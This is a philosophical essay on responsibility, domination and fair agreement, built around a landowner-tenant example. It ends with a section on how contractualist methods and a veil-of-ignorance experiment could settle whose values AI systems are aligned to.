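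Hans Jonas found the source of responsibility in living nature, where Levinas saw only a struggle for survival. As Vogel explains, Jonas held that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, so those who can recognise this good ought to protect it. His model in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) is a newborn child, whose mere breathing obliges the people around it to look after it. Because responsibility grows with power, and technology has made human power enormous, he extended responsibility to future generations and above all to the survival of humanity. The weak point is his starting claim that purposes are good in themselves, for which he claims "intuitive certainty", because someone who lacks that intuition has no reason to accept the rest.

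In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues, without this metaphysics, that a person is responsible for others to the extent that their interests are vulnerable to his actions. He thinks promises and family ties matter because they lead people to depend on us. Responsibility therefore extends to strangers, foreigners, future generations and animals, in proportion to how much our choices affect them. On this view, the owner is responsible for the ill tenant because she will starve without him, even if he never agreed to look after her. Goodin measures a person's duty by how much others depend on him, much as Emerson measured power.

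Awkwardly, this means that a man who seizes a family's field acquires a duty to protect them because he has made them vulnerable to him, when he should never have had them in his power. Goodin recognises that dependence can itself be the problem. In *Reasons for Welfare* (1988), he says that a relation invites exploitation when power is unequal, the weaker party needs what the stronger supplies, the weaker party cannot get it elsewhere, and the stronger can give or withhold it at will. He therefore wants the state to provide necessities as a matter of right.

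Baier, by contrast, thinks we get the most from trust only when the person we trust has discretion. They may both be right about different goods. A patient needs a surgeon who is free to use her judgement, but a tenant is safer if the owner has no discretion over whether she keeps her home.

### Helping without taking over

Someone who is responsible for a weaker person can easily end up running that person's life. Baier responds that trust covers only what one person has entrusted to the other. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her intentions, because nobody entrusted the decoration to her. Løgstrup similarly held that responsibility for another person never means taking over that person's own responsibility.

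The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that even a sincere attempt to imagine oneself in another person's place can go wrong. In a 1997 essay on asymmetrical reciprocity, she discusses a survey connected with Oregon's plan for deciding which medical treatments to fund. Many able-bodied people who tried to imagine life in a wheelchair answered that they would rather be dead. Young concludes that people with different bodies and histories cannot trade places in imagination, and that those who try tend to project their own fears. In asymmetrical reciprocity, people respect each other as equals but accept that their positions are not interchangeable, so they have to ask questions and listen.

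Her argument is also a problem for the veil of ignorance, because parties who might turn out to be anyone have to judge many lives they know only from outside. But babies and some adults cannot answer questions. The people who know them well can often tell what pleases or distresses them. Someone has to decide the rest for them, and a public standard like Nussbaum's list at least gives outsiders a way to check on the carer.

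### More than one dependant

Suppose the owner has 20 to spare. The ill tenant needs 15 to get through the winter. A family in the next valley also needs 15, and ten other owners could help them. The owner's son, who has plenty to eat, would like 20 for a horse.

Levinas concedes that love needs justice as soon as a third person appears. In Vogel's account, justice requires the owner to compare incomparable people and treat them all as having equal rights. But Levinas gives priority to simple acts of generosity, because he fears that people who focus too much on abstract rules will forget the person who needs help. The warning is fair, but it doesn't help the owner choose between two hungry households.

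Goodin can rank the three claims. The ill tenant comes first because she depends on this owner alone, and the son comes last because little that matters to him is at stake. The family's claim falls on all eleven owners, who ought to organise joint help. But if the other ten do nothing, the family depends on this owner as much as the tenant does, and 20 will not feed them both. The owner then has to compare the claims of people who are equally vulnerable to him. Goodin's approach may well need a contractualist procedure for this, perhaps something like Scanlon's method of weighing their objections.

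### Does political equality require moral symmetry?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes such a procedure fundamental to his discourse ethics, in which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion where all have the same right to speak. Axel Honneth, also a German philosopher, holds that people come to respect themselves through mutual recognition, which includes recognising one another as holders of the same rights. On either view, a one-sided responsibility looks dangerous because the dependant has no way to hold the stronger party to account. The ill tenant, for example, gets her 15 if the owner feels called upon to help and otherwise gets nothing.

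Nelson (2010), in *Who is the other to me?*, replies to Habermas and Honneth that social and political equality need not assume that people are morally symmetrical. Drawing on Levinas, he argues that equality is compatible with moral asymmetry and can develop adequately only in relation to it. Actual people meet with unequal resources and opportunities, and he thinks the stronger person is responsible for the other before they have exchanged, negotiated or recognised anything.

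Nelson seems right that equal treatment often begins with someone stronger doing more than his share. An equal right to speak at the village meeting does little for a woman who cannot leave her bed, unless her neighbours hold the meeting at her house. But once the meeting starts, her vote has to count as much as the owner's, whether or not her face moves him. People can have a one-sided responsibility to someone who is their political equal, and she needs both the help and the equality.

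Levinas's version carries a further risk because he addresses his demand to each person, "whoever I may be", including the tenant. A servant brought up to put her master first may take it as only another instruction to do so. Levinas can answer that justice protects her too, as one person among the others, but he then relies on the part of his ethics in which everyone counts equally. The risk is smaller in Goodin's theory, because he ties responsibility to power, and the owner needs little that only this tenant can give him.

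## Can an ethics begin from domination without first assuming equality?

Unlike a baby, who needs someone stronger to look after it, a healthy adult tenant mostly needs her landlord to lose his power to ruin her. Philip Pettit, Iris Marion Young and Elizabeth Anderson all start from power that some adults hold over others but don't need. They all condemn this power, but it is less clear whether they can do so without first assuming, as Rawls and Scanlon do, that those who hold it and those subject to it are equals.

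### Pettit's kindly master

Roman writers used *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on a master's will. Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this republican tradition, argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) that a slave is unfree even under a kindly master, because she does what she likes only as long as he allows it. He builds on Isaiah Berlin's image of options as doors, in which a choice is free if every door is open, including those one doesn't want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper with the power to shut the doors.

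Interference here can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misleading someone about it. Neighbours can do this to one another in many small ways, so Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects the basic liberties. These are choices that everybody can exercise at the same time and that matter for living well in a particular society, such as speaking one's mind or changing jobs. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel, so a tenant whom the owner can evict tomorrow fails it even if she is defiant.

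Pettit would have the law take away the owner's power to evict at will, since the owner's goodwill would leave that power in place. He would also want the state to ensure that the tenant can eat without signing, because otherwise the owner can use her hunger to get terms that put her under his control. But he would not necessarily change the division of the harvest. On his view, free people may differ in wealth as long as the poorer can still look the richer in the eye. A tenant with 30 and a court to protect her may be freer than one with 50 and no court, so the shares alone would not show who is freer.

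In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit says that a person must know about his power in order to dominate anyone. Oddly, this implies that an owner who has never read the eviction clause in his own leases does not dominate his tenants until his lawyer explains it to him. Until then, in Pettit's terms, they face only the possibility of domination.

The 2026 paper is largely a reply to Niko Kolodny, whose *The Pecking Order* (2023) contains perhaps the most serious objection to Pettit's theory. If others dominate the tenant whenever they could interfere if they wanted to, then any group of neighbours who could together drive her out already dominates her. No law can remove that possibility. The citizens who are supposed to check the government could also band together, so everyone would be unfree in every society.

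Pettit answers that a group that might form one day is not yet an agent with power over anyone. The neighbours dominate the tenant only if each knows that the others would back him up, as racist customers in a café might when someone they despise walks in. He compares citizens who check their government to drivers who follow the rules of the road. The drivers share a plan for avoiding collisions but not for attacking cyclists. This is convincing for a country of millions of strangers, but less so for a village where a dozen owners eat together every Sunday and could agree on a new plan over dinner. The tenant would then need a court outside the village, which Pettit could accept, since he wants separate centres of power that check one another.

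Kolodny thinks the real complaint is about standing below another person. On his view, someone can be inferior because others have more influence than she has, or receive more regard for no good reason, even if nobody can interfere with her. His account therefore covers a case that Pettit's leaves out, in which the village still asks only the owners for their opinion after the eviction law passes. But Kolodny also holds that people become inferior only if the parties somehow act on the difference, for instance if the stronger one welcomes it or the weaker one submits. Pettit draws the awkward conclusion that a tenant could then end her inferiority by defying the owner, and could blame herself if she didn't. That seems harsh, since defiance would put her home at risk.

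### Young on oppression without an oppressor

In *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), a reprint of an essay from the late 1980s, Young asks what American social movements have meant by "oppression" since the 1960s. She doubts that one set of criteria could describe the situation of women, Black Americans, old people, disabled people and the working class, so she identifies five conditions instead. A group may well suffer from several of them at once, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) explains.

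| Condition | What it means | In the village |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | One group's work steadily benefits another group | Tenants' labour pays for the schooling of the owners' children |
| Marginalization | The economy has no use for some people | The ill tenant has food but no part in the village's work |
| Powerlessness | Some people take orders and rarely give any | A hired labourer answers to the owner, his manager and the tenant |
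| Cultural imperialism | The dominant group's outlook passes for everyone's | The school teaches that the owners' grandfathers "settled" the valley |
| Violence | People risk attack because of the group they belong to | Owners' sons beat up tenants' sons, and nobody is surprised |

Oppression in Young's sense does not require a tyrant. Some people harm others deliberately, but most of those who keep an oppressive system going are just doing their jobs. They can include a schoolteacher who is fond of the tenants' children and a clerk who files the leases but has never evicted anyone.

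Young also argues that contracts are a poor model for such relations. Individuals who already know who they are can found a choir or a company and agree on its rules. But members of a group like the tenants find themselves in it, and their membership shapes how they speak and what they think they can ask for. A theorist who begins with individuals and their settled aims may therefore miss part of what power has done to them. Scanlon can partly answer this worry with his generic reasons, but Gauthier's bargainers start from their existing preferences.

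Young argues that redistribution cannot end exploitation, because unchanged institutions will keep producing the same inequality. The landowner case partly supports this. Suppose the village takes 20 from every owner who has a tenant and gives it to the tenant. Without a lease there is no transfer, so the owner still gets 40 and the tenant 0. Under Nash's rule they would rewrite the lease to give him 90 and her 10, and the transfer would bring them back to 70 and 30. But if the village takes 20 from him and gives it to her whether or not they sign, each has 20 without a lease and 50 with one. Redistribution can work, then, if it changes what the weaker party has without a lease. Young is still right that money alone doesn't address the control over a tenant's work that Pateman objected to.

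Young's account of who should change the institutions helps with the case of the owner who bought his field in good faith. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), she considers social processes that have unjust consequences across the world, such as the trade in clothes from sweatshops. A person who buys a shirt has usually done nothing wrong, but Young holds that he shares responsibility for the injustice because he takes part in the process that produces it. His responsibility is to join others in changing that process. She reserves blame and punishment for people who have committed identifiable wrongs.

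Young suggests that people decide what to do by considering their power over the process, how much they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act together. In the village, the honest buyer has power and privilege, so he should do a lot even though he is not guilty of the theft. A miller who buys most of the grain may gain little from low rents, but he could refuse to deal with owners who evict people without cause. The tenants have the strongest interest in change, and they can act together if they already have an association. Young therefore thinks they share the responsibility too, though not the blame. She argues that they know most about what needs to change and that reform will probably fail without them.

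Young's model has difficulty with people who do nothing. Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), argued that a person who has a responsibility to act and fails to is sooner or later to blame. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects similarly that the model plays down the American people's culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the war in Iraq. Suppose an owner learns that his grandfather stole the field and ignores every request for help over the next twenty years. Young could criticise him for failing in his political responsibility, but she has no clear way of saying that he owes the tenant's family anything in particular, let alone the 1,800 they lost.

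### Anderson's society of equals

Anderson criticises other egalitarians, many of whom thought by the 1990s that justice should remove the effects of bad luck. Arneson (1999), replying to her, describes the ideal society on this view as one in which people's prospects are unequal only because of their own choices or faulty conduct. In *What is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Anderson argues that this misses what egalitarian movements have fought for, which is the abolition of rank. Her proposal, democratic equality, would end oppression and secure for everyone the abilities needed to take part in society as an equal, including the ability to work, to vote and to appear in public without shame.

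Anderson also thinks that compensation for bad luck can be insulting. A village board might pay the tenant an extra 20 a year and explain in a letter that she gets it because she was born with little talent for farming. She would then have 50, but also an official document that places her below her neighbours.

Anderson would require the owner to give up his rank as well as his power to evict. He could no longer expect tenants to take off their hats, or the court to believe him because of who he is. A division of 70 to 30 does not show whether anyone has such rank or power. Two farmers may earn 70 and 30 because one has better soil, and still treat each other as equals at the market and the village meeting. In another village, tenants may have to use the back door even though they and the owners have 50 each. Anderson has little objection to further differences in income once everyone has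 enough to function as an equal.

It can be hard to tell what counts as treating someone as an inferior. Voigt (2018), in *Relational Equality and the Expressive Dimension of State Action*, discusses the related idea that a state's actions must express equal concern and respect for citizens, and notes that it is unclear how to determine what they express. A council seat reserved for tenants might express respect, or it might suggest that no tenant could win an ordinary seat.

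A more serious objection is that inequality can seem unfair even between people who have no relationship. Suppose families in one valley harvest 100 and families in another harvest 35, which is enough to live on, and the two valleys have never had any contact. Nobody ranks above anybody else, so Anderson seems to have no complaint. Arneson's luck egalitarian would object, because nobody chose to be born on poor soil. Anderson can reply that the gap is unfortunate but not unjust. That is plausible while the valleys stay apart, but the tenant may want to call a theft unjust even if nobody now ranks above her. If she has done well in town and everyone treats her with respect, a society of equals already exists as far as she is concerned, but someone else still holds her grandparents' field.

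### Why is domination wrong?

A person can describe a slave owner's power accurately and still approve of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) notes that for much of history people assumed some humans were inferior by nature. Aristotle held that equals should receive equal treatment, which left a master free to treat a slave as something less. Defenders of slavery in the American South argued that slaves were better off with a master who took responsibility for them. Telling these people that a slave depended on her master's will would have been useless, because they already knew it and thought the arrangement was good.

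The Romans are an even more awkward example for Pettit. They understood what made a slave unfree, and they valued not being slaves themselves. Cicero, whom Pettit quotes, wrote that liberty is not liberty unless it is "equal throughout", but he meant equal among citizens, and he owned slaves. Valuing my own independence gives me a reason to protect it, but not yet a reason to protect yours. A review of Pettit in Bookforum makes much the same point, that freedom is a good and how to distribute it is a further question, ultimately one of justice.

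The starting point of an inquiry can differ from what justifies its conclusions. A judge may start with a tenant's complaint about a locked gate and end by relying on a statute the tenant has never heard of. She learns from the complaint where to look and which facts matter, but the gate is illegal because of the statute. Similarly, a philosopher can start with domination and learn a great deal that he would have missed by starting with an imagined meeting of equals, yet still need a premise about equality to show that domination is wrong.

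How strong a premise Pettit needs depends on what he wants to condemn. If the tenant's suffering counts at all, an owner who whips her for fun is wrong, and many defenders of hierarchy would have agreed. If her interests count as much as the owner's, a lease at 5 is hard to defend. But a utilitarian who accepts this could still approve of Pettit's favourite example, a kindly master whose slaves are healthy and content. To condemn that master in principle, Pettit needs a still stronger premise, something closer to the claim that no adult has a natural right to rule another, so that anyone who holds such power owes the other a justification she could accept.

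Pettit more or less accepts this. He considers measuring a person's freedom by how much undominated choice she has, but rejects the idea because being a free person has traditionally meant being equally free with others. Anderson more explicitly bases her demands on the equal moral worth of persons. She describes equals as people who accept a duty to justify their actions by principles acceptable to one another, which is very close to Scanlon's view. Mills also takes moral equality from the liberals he criticises. None of the three thinks that people actually live as equals, but this is consistent with the premise, which concerns how people ought to treat one another.

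A premise of equal worth is hard to justify because people differ in nearly every respect. Egalitarians therefore look for a property that everyone has to a sufficient degree, even if some have more of it. Rawls chose the capacity to form a view of what is good in life and to have a sense of justice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a property like this excludes some people with severe cognitive disabilities, while a vaguer one such as "humanity" may explain very little. Many egalitarians have stopped looking for such a property. Anyone who begins from domination and then relies on equal worth faces the same problem as the contractualists.

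Young may have the best chance of doing without the premise of equality. She says that all oppressed people face some obstacle to developing their capacities and expressing their needs, which suggests that oppression is wrong because it stunts human lives, not because it makes them unequal. Marx, whose theory of exploitation she draws on, regarded equality as a bourgeois ideal. But when Young turns his theory into a claim about justice, following the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, she concludes that institutions should enable *all* people to develop their capacities without inhibiting similar development in others. An aristocrat who cares about human excellence could reply that some capacities are worth more than others, and that his library depends on someone else's labour. Young can answer him only by insisting that the labourer's development matters enough to justify closing the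 library, so she too relies on a premise about equality, though a weaker one than Anderson's.

Some philosophers reverse the order and value equality because inequality leads to domination and servility. Martin O'Neill calls this non-intrinsic egalitarianism, and Jubb's *The Real Value of Equality* suggests that at least one form of it could satisfy political realists, who distrust moral theories that ignore how politics works. The reversal is convincing for equal shares, since a village might reasonably narrow a 70–30 split between owners and tenants because owners with that much money tend to gain control of the council. But the reversal doesn't work for equal standing, because someone who denied that tenants have equal standing would not mind if the owners controlled them.

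### Shklar and the fear of cruelty

Judith Shklar, a Harvard political theorist who had fled Latvia as a child, tried to start from a premise that needs less agreement. In "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989), she began with the worst evil, which she took to be cruelty and the fear of it, rather than with an account of the highest good. She mainly meant cruelty by governments, with their soldiers, police and prisons. For her, the basic units of political life are the weak and the powerful. Her argument doesn't rely on an imagined agreement, and people can fear cruelty without holding a theory of equal worth.

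One advantage of Shklar's approach is that the tenant does not have to show that 30 is unfair or that her grandparents had a good title. If the owner sends men to break down her door, everyone can recognise what is wrong with that.

Shklar has more trouble than Pettit explaining what is wrong with the kind owner's power. Pettit distinguishes the worry that someone may well use his power from the worry that he has it at all. Only the first worry shrinks as he becomes less likely to do harm, and Shklar's fear is mostly of that sort. She can say that power without limits is almost always abused sooner or later, and that a kind owner's heirs may not be kind. These are often good enough reasons for a law against eviction, and they appeal to people who think Pettit's complaint too subtle. But if the owner were certain to stay kind, and the tenant knew it, Shklar would have much less to object to.

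Shklar does not avoid equality altogether, because fear alone does not tell us whose fear to relieve. The owners in the village may themselves fear the tenants, and a brutal police force might calm them. Shklar answers that every adult should be able to make decisions about her own life without fear or favour, as far as this "is compatible with the like freedom of every other adult". She bases this on the idea that a ban on cruelty should apply to everyone. A frightened person can want protection without that idea, but a state needs it to protect her from someone richer. Shklar's starting point therefore does not assume equality, and a weaker premise than Anderson's is enough for much of what she wants, but her liberalism as a whole still depends on counting everyone's fear.

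### Do we need to know what perfect justice is?

Shklar thought we could identify the worst evils without knowing the best society. Amartya Sen argued for a more general version of this in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). We can compare the heights of two other mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest in the world. Similarly, people can agree that ending a famine or abolishing slavery would make the world more just while disagreeing about what a perfectly just world would be like. Sen thinks a theory of justice should help people make such comparisons, and that a description of perfection is neither necessary nor sufficient for making them.

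In "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010), A. John Simmons defended Rawls's view that nonideal theory depends on an ideal. He argued that a reform can make a society more just now but prevent it from becoming fully just later, so reformers need to know what a fully just society would be like.

Suppose full justice in the village requires equal shares of 50, and the council can adopt only one of two plans. Both would end eviction at will. The charter gives each tenant 40 a year, but in return it confirms the owners' titles and requires every owner's consent for any further change. The tribunal plan gives each tenant only 35 a year and sets up a tribunal to hear claims about the seizure. It has a 40 per cent chance of leading to equal shares after ten years, and otherwise nothing more will change.

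Sen's method seems to favour the charter, because 40 is better than 35. He could object that he would never look at one year alone, but the charter also comes out ahead over thirty years. It brings each tenant 1,200, while the tribunal plan brings her 1,350 if it succeeds and 1,050 if it fails, or 1,170 on average. Simmons's reasoning favours the tribunal, because under the charter a single owner can prevent equal shares for ever.

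The disagreement disappears if the tribunal has a better than even chance of success, since Sen can then prefer it too. He could also count the loss of any prospect of equal shares as an injustice in its own right. But as long as the odds are against the tribunal, Simmons would be asking today's tenants to give up 5 a year for an outcome that may never come, and a tenant of seventy has good reason to refuse. Simmons also considers how serious an injustice is, so he might advise otherwise if 35 meant hunger. Sen could easily give the higher figure too much weight, since the owners are offering 40 because the charter would end any inquiry into how they got the land.

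For someone who starts from domination, the owners' veto is the charter's worst feature. Sen's method can account for the veto only if the people making the comparison think to list it. Simmons's approach gives them a reason to look for it, because they have to ask what each reform makes impossible. His approach also requires saying what the reform is for, and a contract theory can help with that. The council could use Rawls's principles or Scanlon's test to decide whether equal shares are worth waiting for.

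### Combining the two starting points

Much of the apparent conflict between beginning with equals and beginning with unequal power is about what to do first. A village council could start by finding out who can evict whom, who is afraid to speak and whose evidence the court ignores. It could then remove the worst of these powers and ask which rents nobody could reasonably reject. Equal moral standing would justify the whole process, even though the council began with the leases. Forst recommended something like this, and nothing in Pettit or Anderson rules it out.

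Contractualists and theorists who begin from domination still disagree about who should have a say. Scanlon gives similar reasons the same importance whoever has them, so the owner's worries about security count as much as the tenant's. Shklar, in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), wanted people to hear the victims first, because those who are better off are quick to call an injustice a misfortune. Young went further in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), proposing public money to help oppressed groups organise and a veto for them over policies that affect them directly, such as land use on Indian reservations. A contractualist could accept a temporary veto for the tenants to offset the owners' influence. But somebody must decide when the veto is no longer needed, and the owners will think it can end long before the tenants do.

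Starting from domination explains quite well why an owner who loses the power to evict at will has not lost a freedom to which he was entitled. Pettit does not count that power among the basic liberties, because an owner and his tenant cannot both have the last word about the same house. The baseline for the owner's income is less settled. Pettit would judge the rules of property by the eyeball test, and Anderson would ask whether people with 70 and 30 can live together as equals. Both compare the present situation with one without domination, not with what the tenant's family would have had if nobody had taken the field. A theorist who begins from domination may therefore overlook history as much as one who begins from the original position, unless, like Mills, he builds it into the theory.

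These theories conflict most sharply over whether the powerful may veto reform. Buchanan's insistence on consent gives every owner a veto, and Gaus comes close to doing the same. Scanlon counts only reasonable objections. Theorists who begin from domination tend to reject a veto for the powerful outright, since the power to withhold consent is a large part of what they object to. They still have to explain why a law passed over the owners' protests doesn't dominate the owners.

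Pettit answers with what he calls the tough-luck test. Someone who loses a public decision should have good reason to regard the loss as bad luck and not as the necessary result of other people's ill will. The owner loses 20 under a law that requires equal shares. He has lost a vote but is not dominated if he had an equal share in controlling the council, he could challenge the law in court, and the same procedure would have produced the law even if nobody disliked him. The test gives him a hearing but not a veto. The standard is high, though, and a council full of angry tenants might well fail it.

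Owners may also have a veto in practice that no theory gives them, for example if they can leave the fields unplanted for a year or pay men to stop the court's officers at the gate. A theorist who started from domination will probably notice this sooner than one who assumed that everyone would comply. But the council then has to decide how much to offer the owners for their cooperation, and the tenants cannot work that out from Pettit's account of why owners are not entitled to a veto.

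## Can a fair agreement settle whose values an AI system serves?

A company that trains an AI system has much the same practical veto as landowners who can leave their fields unplanted, because it decides which principles to train into the system, whatever the users agree among themselves. Researchers call the task of making a system follow chosen values or principles "value alignment", and several have turned to contract theory to say whose values those should be.

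*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) set most of the terms of this debate. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, divides alignment into a technical part, getting a system to follow given values reliably, and a normative part, deciding what those values should be. He doubts that engineers can finish the first part and leave the second for later. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. This resembles utilitarian reasoning, so it may be easier to build a system that maximises something than one that respects rights or takes account of what people could reasonably reject. Engineers may therefore favour some values over others before anyone has discussed them.

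A system also cannot simply learn its values by watching people. Somebody has to decide whose behaviour it learns from, and whether to leave out cruel or fanatical people. Gabriel adds, citing Sen, that people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little. If an assistant inferred a tenant's wishes from the leases she had signed, it would help her get another lease at 30.

Some people hope instead to find the true moral theory and build it into AI systems. Gabriel replies that even if someone found it, they could not prove it to everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who disagrees, which he warns could lead to domination. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles for people who will go on disagreeing. Like Rawls, he starts from the conviction that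 people are free and equal, and does not try to derive it.

### Gabriel's three routes

Gabriel's first proposal is an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same principles for their own reasons. Human rights are his main candidate. The rights with the widest support mostly forbid acts such as violence and give an AI system little guidance on what to aim for. Rights to food or health care would give it more, but fewer people accept them.

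He also considers the many published codes of AI ethics. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 of them in 2019 and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but often used these words in different senses. Companies had written the largest share, and few documents came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. A consensus can therefore reflect unequal power simply because of who took part in drafting it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) concludes that shared principles are legitimate only if people's right to speak about them has been recognised beforehand.

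The second proposal is the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position or moral beliefs. Gabriel expects that they would want AI systems to be safe and perhaps open to human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose. On a strong version of this principle, an AI system would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people.

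The third draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A system could keep adding up what people want, or people could discuss its principles and vote on them. Kenneth Arrow and others proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a single ranking can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions, so any method will have some defect. Voting can still work among people with unequal resources. In 2022, the University of Exeter described an experiment in which players with unequal funds invested in a common pool and then voted on how to share the proceeds. They preferred a policy designed by an AI system to both equal shares and shares proportional to contributions. But the experimenters had decided to hold a vote and had chosen the options.

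### A speech rule for a thousand users

Gabriel thinks these routes can be combined in some ways, but they can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose 1,000 people use an AI assistant to write posts for a shared forum, and 100 of them belong to a religious minority. Under a strict rule, the assistant will not write anything that mocks a religion. This makes each of the other 900 users worse off by 1 unit, because they lose some harmless jokes. Under a loose rule, the assistant will write nearly anything. This makes each member of the minority worse off by 6 units, because other users target them with the resulting posts. Letting each user choose a setting would not protect the minority, since the harm comes from what other people ask for.

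| Method | Strict rule | Loose rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 900 | 600 | Loose |
| Smallest loss for the worst-placed person (maximin) | 1 | 6 | Strict |
| Vote by a panel of 100 that mirrors the users | 10 votes | 90 votes | Loose |

The panel's members are assumed to vote for their own interests, and a good discussion might change some minds. Even so, a vote doesn't measure how much each person has at stake. If each member of the minority lost 60 units under the loose rule instead of 6, the total loss would be 6,000, far more than the 900 under the strict rule, and the panel would still favour the loose rule by 90 to 10.

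The veil of ignorance does not settle the matter either. A chooser who follows Harsanyi picks the loose rule, because she expects to lose 0.6 under it and 0.9 under the strict one. If she follows maximin instead, she picks the strict rule. All these methods are impartial, in that nobody's wealth or influence affects the result, but the minority's protection depends entirely on which method the company picks.

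*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk listed by the AI & Humanity Lab, considers cases where people disagree about values and have claims of different strengths. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends adding some randomness to automated decisions. In this example, the minority's claims add up to 600 and the majority's to 900, so a lottery might give the strict rule a 40 per cent chance. That is better than none, but if the loose rule wins, each member of the minority still loses 6.

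### Fair claims and agreed roles

Many developers have a simpler aim, which is for a system to do what its user intends, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) argue that both aims are incomplete when a system affects several parties. On the forum, for example, an assistant that helps one user write a joke may harm the person the joke is about. Gabriel and Keeling also think the aims have the wrong kind of justification, because the aims do not take seriously the need to justify a system's actions to the people affected. In their view, a system should follow principles that come out of fair processes, and these may differ from one setting to another.

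The theory clearly implies that a company's power to build the system gives it no special authority over what the system should do, just as owning the only mill in a valley would not entitle the miller to set everybody's rent. But the theory depends heavily on what "fair" means. The company could adopt the loose rule after a vote or the strict rule after a maximin argument, and claim either way that the process was fair.

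Levine and colleagues also count Tan Zhi-Xuan's work as contractualist. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues argue that each AI system should be aligned with standards that suit its social role, rather than with people's preferences, and that the people with a stake in that role should agree on the standards. Suppose a landowner buys an assistant to negotiate his leases. If it serves only his preferences, it will press for 85 and hide what tenants elsewhere pay. If its role is to advocate for him, the agreed standards might let it press for a good price but not deceive the tenant. If its role is to arbitrate, it should not take his side.

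An agreed standard for the role improves on following whoever pays, but the tenant's protection then depends on how people reach that agreement. If owners can manage without such assistants and tenants badly need them to find land, owners can insist on a standard that lets the assistants conceal information. Tenants might accept it because a biased service would be better for them than none.

### An experiment with trees

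Most of this argument concerns what people would choose if they had to be impartial. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what people actually choose. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom online and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from separate fields, some dense and others sparse, and earned a larger bonus for harvesting more trees. An AI assistant would help some of the group, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. One option was "Collect as many trees as possible", which sent the assistant to the dense fields. The other was to collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs,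 as in Rawls's thought experiment, while the others already knew.

The table gives the odds that people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, divided by the same odds for people who knew their position. A ratio of 1 would mean the veil made no difference.

| Study | What was different | Recruited | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written version of the task | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
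| 2 | The same task with more people | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | A game played in real time | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | The principles were called only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference (p = .21) |

A majority of participants behind the veil of ignorance told the assistant to help the worst-off. The two large studies give the best estimates of the effect's size, which are well below the first study's.

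Weidinger and colleagues then randomly assigned participants a new field and asked what they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a good field and would have gained by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and then moved to a poor field, the corresponding figures were only 29% and 33%. These results give some support to Rawls's hope that people will stand by principles they chose in ignorance. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping to their principle.

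These people may have been fair or only cautious. In the first study, mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the study measured attitudes to risk with a general questionnaire but took mentions of fairness from explanations that participants gave after choosing. Someone who has just voted to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. The fourth study is also puzzling, because people behind the veil still favoured the worst-off when they knew the others were bots, to whom nobody owes fairness.

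The fifth study is the most important limit on the result. When participants saw the same bar charts of who would get what without the descriptions, the veil made no significant difference to their choices. The word "disadvantaged" may explain part of the effect. Google DeepMind (2023) told the public that the pattern appeared consistently in all five variations, but the paper does not report this for the fifth.

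People also had only two principles to choose from. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, the researchers call their study a proof of concept with a relatively small number of British participants. In earlier experiments on income, Frohlich and colleagues found support for mixed principles that guarantee a minimum and then raise the total. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, a 2019 paper by Huang, Greene and Bazerman, is closer to Harsanyi's prediction than to Rawls's.

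For questions of unequal power, the study's setting matters more than its sample size. Everyone got their field by lot, and nobody had taken it from someone else. Nobody owned the assistant either, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest that later studies test what happens when one party does. An owner might well feel entitled to the assistant's help, and other people might agree.

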